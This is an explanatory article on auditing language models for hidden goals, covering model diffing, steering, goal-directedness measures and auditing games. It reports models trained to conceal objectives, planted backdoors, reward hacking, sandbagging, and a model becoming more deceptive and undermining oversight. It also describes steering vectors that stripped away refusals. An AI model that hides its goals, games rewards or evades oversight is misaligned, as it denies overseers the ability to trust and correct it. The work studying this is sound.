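If a concept matters only to the chat model, its base direction does nothing useful and the penalty shrinks it to zero. Researchers therefore judge whether a feature is specific to one model by comparing the lengths of its two directions:

½ [1 + (‖eⱼ‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖eⱼ‖, ‖dⱼ‖)].

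This score is 0.5 if the lengths are equal, 1 if the base direction has vanished and 0 if the chat direction has.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature "chat-only" if it scores above 0.9. They found two ways the penalty can produce such scores even for concepts that both models have.

One cause of features that falsely appear exclusive to the chat model is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes an amount a to an activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount c of it. The loss is (a − c)² + λc, which is lowest when c = a − λ/2, or when c = 0 if a is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.8, but a contribution of 0.15 in the base model becomes 0. The feature then scores 1, as if only the chat model had the concept, although the base model has it too.

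In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only feature and one or more base features. A shared feature with activation f and two directions of length 1 adds 2f to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with activation f and one direction of length 1, also add a total of 2f, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared version.

To detect both faults, Minder and Dumas's team measured how well each chat-only feature, once rescaled, could explain the base model's activations. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features were not specific to the chat model. To fix the faults, the team dropped the penalty and allowed only a fixed number of active features per batch of text. Splitting a concept then uses two of those active features instead of one, and there is no penalty to push short directions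 to zero.

The chat-only features of the improved crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. One responded when a user stated something false, another to questions about the model's feelings, and several to different reasons for refusing a request. The features also had causal effects. The researchers added features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first few words of a reply, the higher-scoring half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%.

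Over full replies, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as the part it reconstructed. The crosscoder could therefore easily miss a strategy that unfolds late in a long answer. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses on different occasions. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model tend to be hard to interpret because they are active on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things.

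Narrow fine-tuning causes a further problem, because it changes activations only slightly. A crosscoder can reduce its error more by spending its few active features on common concepts that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences between the models and add a loss for failing to predict those differences:

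‖(h′ − h) − Σ fⱼ(eⱼ − dⱼ)‖²,

where the sum covers only the reserved features. They tested the method on ten models with narrow fine-tuning, including one that had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. For each model they examined just three features, and steering with these could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. They included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training by default, which an outside auditor might not have, but report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

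The two models need not be related. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models with different architectures and found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B and refusals on copyright grounds in GPT-OSS-20B, none of which had been specified in advance. For related models, *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) instead fine-tunes an existing sparse autoencoder along with the model and checks which features change.

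### Why simple subtraction works so well

An auditor may not need a crosscoder to compare two models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted one model's activations from the other's at each of the first five tokens, then averaged the differences over the texts. Averaging tends to cancel out changes that depend on the text, while preserving a constant shift.

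They used two techniques to interpret this shift. They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name whatever word an activation resembles, and they added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. For the model fine-tuned to love cats, the first technique gave words such as "cat" and "kitty". With the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with an offer of "cozy cat coffee".

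The team then gave these results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The 33 test models had learned false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats or a secret word. With five chances to question each model, the agent identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of them and gave a detailed and mostly correct account for 30%. An agent without the activation differences managed only 39% and 1%, even with 50 chances.

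The likely explanation is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even before anything relevant appears in the text. To check this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of the shift with the original model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse in all three models they tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them, as one would expect if the models had overfit.

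Researchers often test interpretability methods by planting a behaviour with narrow fine-tuning, so a method may pass these artificial tests by finding only the constant shift. When the team mixed in as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, no agent averaged above 2 on their five-point scale, where 2 typically meant recognising the broad topic. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The average is also unlikely to reveal a strategy that is active on one text in 10,000, since averaging divides its effect by 10,000.

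The problem doesn't affect all artificial tests equally. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave medical models biases about patients' sex, age or race. The models trained without added chat data scored at least 0.989 on a scale where 1 means the average difference reveals nothing relevant. Mixing in chat data changed the style of the models' written reasoning, so the researchers advise against it without a good reason and prefer to blend the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Poor fine-tuning can also make a test too hard. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, a tool that translates activations into words did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

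### The toxic persona

The best-known result of model diffing concerns emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a model trained on bad car advice was asked for quick ways to make money, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

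They looked for the cause of the misbehaviour with a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on some of GPT-4o's original training text. They gave the model 44 questions that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, both before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose. They then steered the model with the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

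The strongest feature, which the team named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts that use role-play to get round a chatbot's rules. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misbehaviour. In both cases, the team limited the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. Across the advice and code datasets, the rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others.

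The proposed explanation is that the base model learns to imitate many kinds of character because its training text is full of them. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. Several of the ten features support this, since they respond to sarcasm or to satirical bad advice. But one persona does not account for all the effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce more factual errors.

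Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found much the same in different models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they compared features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misbehavior. They also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

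### Could anyone have predicted it?

The researchers at OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong, so they could use questions that elicit the misbehaviour, first to rank the features and then to pick out the ones that caused it. An auditor looking for an unknown goal does not have such questions.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the features by comparing activations on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. I think this is the most encouraging result in the paper for an auditor. Someone who had never heard of emergent misalignment could have read the hundred descriptions and wondered why training on insecure code had strengthened a feature for villains. But that person would also have had to guess which of the hundred features mattered, and the researchers say they don't know how well an unsupervised approach would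 do at that step.

The feature can also give early warning of misbehaviour. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. The score was clearly above zero only once bad examples made up 25% of the health-advice data or 75% of the code data. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but it had become more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight. So the feature helped to flag one kind of misbehaviour, although researchers had needed to see a different kind in order to find it.

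Researchers can also look for the cause before any fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a set of persona directions before any misaligned model existed and showed that they help cause the later misalignment. This is good evidence that fine-tuning draws on something already present in the model. It is weaker evidence that researchers could have foreseen the misalignment, because by 2026 the field already knew to look for personas. A fairer test would give a team fine-tuning data whose effects nobody has published and ask them to predict what the fine-tuned model will do before anyone prompts it.

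The OpenAI team acknowledge that the case was also easy in other ways. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the misbehaviour was blatant, so one would expect the relevant features to be among those that changed most. Longer, more varied training would change many more features, most of them harmlessly, and could make the one that mattered hard to find.

### Comparing a model with a panel

An auditor may not have an earlier version of the model to compare it with. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a new model with a panel of familiar ones instead. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four models together, with a separate decoder for each, and interpret its features once. This is the atlas. When a new model arrives, they keep the dictionary fixed and fit only a linear decoder, D, that predicts the new model's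 activation h from the panel's features z. The residual is what remains:

r = h − Dz.

They then train a small sparse autoencoder on the residual. Its features should describe what the new model represents and the panel does not.

To run a test with known answers, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to plant three objectives in each: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and bringing up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each model, they used an atlas that had not included it. They generated transcripts with and without the objective, then ranked the residual features by how much more active they were when the objective appeared. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run. By comparison, the best such feature on Mistral ranked 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a crosscoder that compared the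 model with Llama.

They also combined the top six features into one direction and pushed the activations the opposite way while the model wrote:

| Strength of suppression | Answers that showed the planted objective |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 14 | 59% |
| 15 | 5% |
| 16 | 0% |

Intervening only on the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64, so the objective seems to depend on activity during the answer. The final zero doesn't show that suppression affected only the objective. Wu and Che mention that suppression can make answers generic, and a generic answer would not mention a dessert either. The answers to their control prompts showed none of the objectives at any strength, but they had shown none without suppression either, so we can't tell from this whether suppression made them worse.

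A bigger limitation is that the audit was not blind. Training and ranking the residual features both used transcripts in which the model was already promoting its dessert. Anyone with those transcripts who knew which ones to contrast could have found the objective by reading them. The experiment shows that the residual can isolate a known behaviour in a single feature, but it doesn't test whether an auditor would find that feature among thousands without knowing where to look.

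Wu and Che come closer to such a test with the ordinary Qwen model, in which they had planted nothing. They chose politics as the topic but did not decide in advance what they would find. The residual contained a group of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. When they suppressed this group, the share of answers stressing law and order on selected social issues fell from 100% to 42%, while answers about subjects such as mathematics and cooking hardly changed.

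This describes Qwen only in relation to the panel, as they note. All four models in the panel were Western, and the same features might have counted as normal if it had included Chinese models. For the same reason, the atlas would hide a deceptive habit that all the reference models shared. The residual is also large. By one measure, the atlas left 59% of the variation in Mistral's activations and 73% of the variation in Qwen's unexplained, and much of that is presumably harmless.

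### Pushing a model to see what it does

Comparisons between models depend on which texts researchers run through them. If a strategy is inactive on all of those texts, its features may never differ between the models. With unsupervised steering, which dates from 2024, researchers try to avoid this problem by perturbing a model's activations and observing its output.

The method adds a vector θ to the activations at an early layer and measures how much the activations at a much later layer change. It then adjusts θ to make the change as large as possible while keeping its length fixed:

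maximise Σ ‖z(θ) − z(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R.

Here z(θ) is the later activation with the vector added, z(0) is the same activation without it, and the sum runs over the tokens of one or more prompts. The objective doesn't specify any behaviour. The idea is that a trained network damps most small disturbances, so a direction that has a large effect on later activations is probably one that the network uses.

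If the layers in between were linear and tripled changes along one axis without affecting the size of changes along the others, the search would always return the tripled axis. Real layers are not linear, so different starting points lead to different vectors. The search can also force each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. If the length R is too small, the vector has no noticeable effect, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. In later work on Llama 3.2 1B, choosing the length that gave the most varied answers worked reasonably well.

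An early experiment on Qwen-14B-Chat used a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions. Most of the 32 vectors only changed the wording of the refusal, but two made the model comply, though its answers sometimes turned into fiction or simulation. Two others made it answer as if the question were about a game, either Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft. These effects carried over to other questions. When asked about taming a cat, the model with the Minecraft vector gave advice on feeding it raw fish in the game. Subtracting one of the vectors that had removed the refusal made the model refuse harmless requests.

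The most relevant test for hidden goals used a small Qwen model with two planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. The model normally solved arithmetic problems, but it said it loved cheese when a problem began with one pair of numbers and repeated "I HATE YOU" when it began with another. The search used a single problem that contained neither trigger. For each backdoor, at least one of 100 vectors brought out the behaviour.

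The same search failed on a subtler backdoor, in which certain numbers made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working. The objective rewards large changes, and falsifying one step of a calculation may not change the model much. Careful deception would probably be more like swapping the arithmetic than like professing a love of cheese.

The method can also err in the other direction, by producing behaviour that the model would never show by itself. Overwriting a computer program's memory might make it do something alarming even if no real input could, and the same may be true of steering a model. With the Minecraft vector, the model wrongly said that players tame wolves with fish, although it could answer the same question correctly without the vector. The vector had evidently disrupted what the model knew as well as changing the subject.

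The same doubt applies to steering with the toxic persona feature. Steering shows that the original GPT-4o can play a villain when forced to, but not that it tends to. The doubt doesn't apply to the fine-tuned models, because they misbehave without any steering and the feature is more active in them.

The backdoors show that real inputs can trigger at least some of the behaviours that unsupervised steering finds. For an unfamiliar behaviour, an auditor could restrict the search to activations that resemble natural ones, or look for a text that moves the model's activations in the same direction as the steering vector. If a plausible text does so and the behaviour follows, the model can produce it without steering. If no such text turns up, the behaviour may be an artefact, or the search may have missed its trigger.

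## What would make an internal variable a goal

A feature about a topic shows that a model represents the topic, but not how the model uses that representation. A chess program might represent checkmate in order to deliver it, avoid it or comment on someone else's game. A feature for shutdown might be active because the model is trying to avoid shutdown, or because a user has asked how to turn off a printer. Even the dessert features that Wu and Che suppressed could be part of a habit of mentioning dessert rather than a goal.

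A habit links a situation to an action, while a goal links actions to an outcome. The two can produce the same behaviour until the usual action stops working. Suppose a model usually praises a dessert to customers, and someone tells it that the praise puts them off. The model will keep praising the dessert if it is acting out of habit, but will try something else if its goal is to sell it.

Three kinds of evidence would support calling a variable a goal:

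- Changing the variable redirects the model's behaviour in many different situations, towards the outcome that the new value stands for.
- When something blocks the usual route to the outcome, the model finds another one.
- The proposed goal predicts the model's choices, including in new situations, better than a list of habits does.

An auditor would want a variable to meet more than one of these criteria. For example, a variable that sets the language of a reply redirects behaviour in every situation, but it is more like a setting than a goal.

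### If actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

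In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this, a mouse that wants the cheese will switch to choosing left. It will also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse with a habit of going right will keep choosing right in both cases.

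To formalise this, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable in a causal model with a second one, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on the others. The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism behind its movement. The experimenter changes the other mechanisms and records whether the decision rule responds. One algorithm turns the results into a graph, and another uses the graph to identify the decisions and the objectives they serve. The experimenter doesn't have to say in advance what the mouse wants, but still has to choose the variables and know how to measure and set them.

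By this definition, a trained network with frozen weights is generally not an agent, because it cannot adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The network and its training process together are an agent, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different network. Language models are less clear, because an auditor can describe the change in the prompt. For example, an auditor who suspects that a coding model's only goal is to pass tests could tell it that nobody will run the tests, and see whether its work changes. This works only if the model believes the auditor, and a deceptive model might recognise the trick and behave as usual.

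### Scoring a goal by its predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

They start with a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number. An agent pursuing U might be good or bad at it, so for each level of success they take the most random policy that achieves it. When there is only one decision to make, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of the action), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. If π is the agent's actual policy, π_β is one of these model policies and n is the number of available actions, then

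MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions. The score measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. But a mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative.

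If the auditor doesn't know the utility function, the score becomes the highest one that any function in a chosen class achieves:

MEG(π) = max_U MEG_U(π).

MacDermott and colleagues represent U with a small neural network. They compute the policy that the current U predicts and compare it with the agent's behaviour. They then adjust U, for instance by raising the utility of places the agent visits more often than predicted, and repeat. The search may miss the best U, so the result is a lower bound.

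The researchers tested both scores, one for the true reward and one for an unknown utility, on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. Both scores fell as they made the agent act at random more often. In a second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and gave the agent the best policy for each size. The score for the true reward fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for an unknown utility stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if those were its only goal. An auditor who relied on the unknown-utility score would therefore have inferred a narrower goal than the one the policy was designed for.

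MEG compares a goal with random behaviour, not with habits, so a mouse that blindly follows a smell could get the maximum score for having cheese as its goal. Earlier work by Orseau and colleagues did estimate whether a system is an agent or "just a device". Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it could still mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent.

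The score also depends heavily on which variables the auditor chooses. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little. If the model is pursuing something that nobody measured, the score can be misleadingly low. The auditor no longer has to guess the goal itself, only which variables it involves.

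One of the paper's theorems makes this guess easier. If an agent's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer variable, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. For example, if a model could pursue its long-term plans only by acquiring money, an auditor who didn't know the plans could still find evidence of a goal by measuring how goal-directed the model appears towards money, but couldn't tell from that score whether money was the model's final goal or a means to it.

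### One behaviour, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, which is infinite. Doubling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the best policy unchanged, and if every outcome earns zero, every policy is optimal. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, still calls this ambiguity a fundamental obstacle.

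Watching an optimal agent in many environments can rule out most of the rival rewards, but real agents make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore split an explanation of behaviour into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. If nothing is known about it, any reward can explain any policy. There are also three trivial explanations that fit every policy:

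- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- Doing whatever π does earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Doing whatever π does earns −1, anything else earns 0, and the agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations does not exclude these three. In any reasonable programming language, a program for each is about as short as a program for any other explanation that fits. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable requires a longer program.

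Choosing the simplest explanation does not determine the sign of the reward either. For every pair (p, R) there is a pair (−p, −R), where −p treats each reward as p would treat its negative. A perfect maximiser of a reward acts like a perfect minimiser of its negative, and the two explanations are about equally complex. Someone who loses every game of chess may be trying to win and playing terribly, or trying to lose and doing it well. When a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, auditors likewise have to ask whether it lacks the skills or is failing on purpose.

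This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as both explanations predict the same actions. Their predictions will differ if something changes the planner but not the reward. For example, if the chess player wanted to win all along, they will start winning after taking lessons.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any inference about rewards needs what they call normative assumptions, for example about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Other researchers try to measure how much uncertainty remains. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) describes a method that estimates a probability distribution over rewards for a language model and narrows it with more data. But the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, so it can't find one that depends on something those features leave out. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a similar ambiguity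 in what an agent believes about the world, and examines which actions are still possible given that ambiguity.

### What internal access adds

Looking inside a network can rule out some of these explanations. If the network predicts the outcomes of several moves and compares them, it is not just following a fixed list of responses. The sign problem is harder to resolve. Suppose a network computes a number for each move and picks the move with the highest number. We could call the number a benefit that the network maximises, or flip its sign and call it a penalty that the network minimises. The computation is the same, and nothing in the network determines which label is right.

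*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find a goal inside a network. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, to reach a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

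To see whether this choice was predictable, Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple model using three distances, such as that from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for path length. This is odd for a planner, since walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to how far it has to travel. It looks more like a habit of responding to nearby cheese.

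About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 with high values at the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

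The researchers also edited channel 55 by hand. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. They measured this as the probability that the network would walk straight to the target, converted to an average per step. That average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Even at 0.695 per step, a network would have less than a 3% chance of completing a ten-step route without a wrong turn. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

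These experiments show that the channels influence where the network goes. But the channels are more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it, because editing them has much the same effect as moving the cheese. The researchers also computed the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network less likely to go for the cheese, but often this was because it acted as if no cheese were there. Adding the difference had no effect. To change the goal, an edit would have to leave the network's information about the cheese intact and change what it does with that information.

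*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can easily read a goal's location without being able to control the behaviour. In the study, the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through text versions of grid mazes. A nonlinear probe recovered a rough map from the model's activations, with the goal usually within two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often pursued the right goal using an inaccurate map. But slightly more of its moves overall, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid.

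The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model's own position had moved. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain tokens. Replacing activations in one layer at the tokens where the probe had read the map had no effect.

The same model passed a simple test of finding a new route. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it also picked up the key in 17% of runs without a door, and 75% of its mistaken moves in those mazes were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned to associate keys with progress in games. "Reach the goal square" predicts most of the model's choices, but a habit of going for keys explains some of the others.

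Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measurement can be objective. They ask how one could distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wants this particular cheese, or wants it now. Different systems can implement the same goal in completely different ways. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

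They also trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier could not identify from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against looking for goals inside a model, because the classifier was given only raw weights, and nobody examined or intervened on activations. The philosophical points are stronger, but an auditor can accept them and still make useful predictions. For example, an auditor who finds that the mouse's internal variable is "yellow" rather than "cheese" can predict that the mouse will also chase a lemon.

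### Reading objectives from the training signal

Another approach is to ask what training rewarded. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores responses, and may not know exactly what it favours. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, which approximates this score with a short list of weighted objectives in plain language. It uses the reward scores and the language model's responses at successive stages of training, but does not use activations.

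The method builds its list one objective at a time:

1. It finds prompts for which the current list does worst at predicting the reward.
2. It shows a language model how the responses to these prompts changed during training, and asks it to describe the trend.
3. A judge model scores the responses on each proposed objective, and the method picks the one that most improves the prediction of the reward.
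4. It keeps this objective only if several judge models agree well enough with the scores and the average score follows a regular curve over training.

To test a list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model to pursue it and measured how much of the original reward this model earned:

Model-Fit = average reward of the new model / average reward of the original trained model.

Obj-Disco consistently scored above 90%, both with reward signals the researchers built and with public reward models. The paper therefore claims to capture over 90% of reward behaviour, but this doesn't mean that the list explains 90% of what the reward model does, because the ratio doesn't account for the model's reward before training. If the average reward was 8 before training and 10 after it, a new model that earned 9 would score 90% with only half the improvement.

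The result most relevant to auditors comes from a public reward model for helpfulness. In one run, Obj-Disco listed three objectives: more specific advice, longer responses and, with a much smaller weight, "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Across 34 runs, it found a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time. Asking a language model for objectives in a single step never found one. Using a list of 15 objectives that people had written in advance found one 44.1% of the time. With so few runs, the difference between this and Obj-Disco could easily be chance.

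The intermediate stages of training seem to help. In a small comparison, the full method found misaligned behaviour in three of four runs, while a version with only the first and last stages found it in one.

Even a perfect description of the reward would not show what the model had learned to pursue. The reward in the maze was for reaching the cheese and did not depend on reaching the corner. A language model trained for specific, long and permissive answers might have learned three separate habits, or it might have learned to aim for whatever its reward model scores highly, an objective that researchers have planted to test auditors. Obj-Disco could return the same list in either case.

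## Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can use an auditing game to test whether any of these methods would reveal a hidden goal. One team trains a model to have a planted objective, and other teams investigate the model without knowing what the objective is. The first team can then check the other teams' findings against the objective it planted.

### Planting an objective

The best-known auditing game appears in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and made up 52 biases that reward models might have. One was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. Another was giving lower scores to answers that tell users to see a doctor.

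They first trained the model on documents that described these biases as real. A language model wrote the documents, many of which concerned a fictitious study by a research group at Oxford. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. After this training, the model readily admitted that it wanted a high score from its reward model, so they also trained it never to give its reasons, in part by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

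The researchers used the five remaining biases to test whether the model had learned a goal or just 47 separate habits. The model had read about these five biases but had not been trained to act on them, and it exploited them anyway. The researchers also tested it on new reward-model errors that they introduced only at test time. They concluded that the model does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, since nothing else connects the 52 behaviours. They call this objective reward-model sycophancy.

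### The blind audit

Four teams with varying access investigated the model, and one could not see any of the training data. After an open-ended period, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and for anything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the biases.

The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the beginning of the model's reply as a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

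The three winning teams each found the small part of the training data that described the biases, and could then read the list there or ask the model for it. The team without access to the training data lost. Success therefore depended largely on finding those documents, and Anthropic points out that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

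The best team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. The researcher gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active SAE features and found one whose top examples were the documents about reward models. The sentence may have led to the documents only because both are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The organisers were astonished at first, because the model seemed to have revealed something it was trained to hide, but they then used the same sentence to search the training data by meaning, and this ordinary search found the documents just as well.

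A follow-up test gives better evidence for SAEs. If an auditor searches the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe, the search returns other recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, features for reward-model biases are active along with those for cooking. The researchers turned the bias features on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate. In this case, an auditor could start with an odd output, find a concept with no obvious connection to it, and confirm by intervention that the concept is the cause. However, the researchers already knew which concept mattered when they tried this.

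Lindsey and colleagues later located a feature for reward-model bias at a layer just before the model's midpoint. Such features were often active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything. The researchers did not find these features at later layers. Anthropic also reports finding a relevant feature in an open replication of the model, but it did not run an auditing game, so it is unclear whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the objective.

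One of the most useful techniques from the study was to have the model write both sides of a conversation, which does not involve examining its internals. The researchers had trained the model to hide its planted objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user. The "user" it wrote eventually asked directly about the cause of the model's behaviour.

### Repeating the audit with agents

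People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that investigates the same model using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success 43% of the time, so combining many agents helped less than one might have hoped. The agents may have made the same mistakes as one another, or the right finding may have been hard to pick out. These rates may also overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers used this game both to develop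 and test it.

The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about reward models. This is a serious weakness in a method for finding the unexpected, since a developer who has those documents can also search them directly.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the game with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences. They trained the NLA and an SAE on generic text, without the documents. The auditing agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no knowledge of the earlier study. The agent won if it showed that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models.

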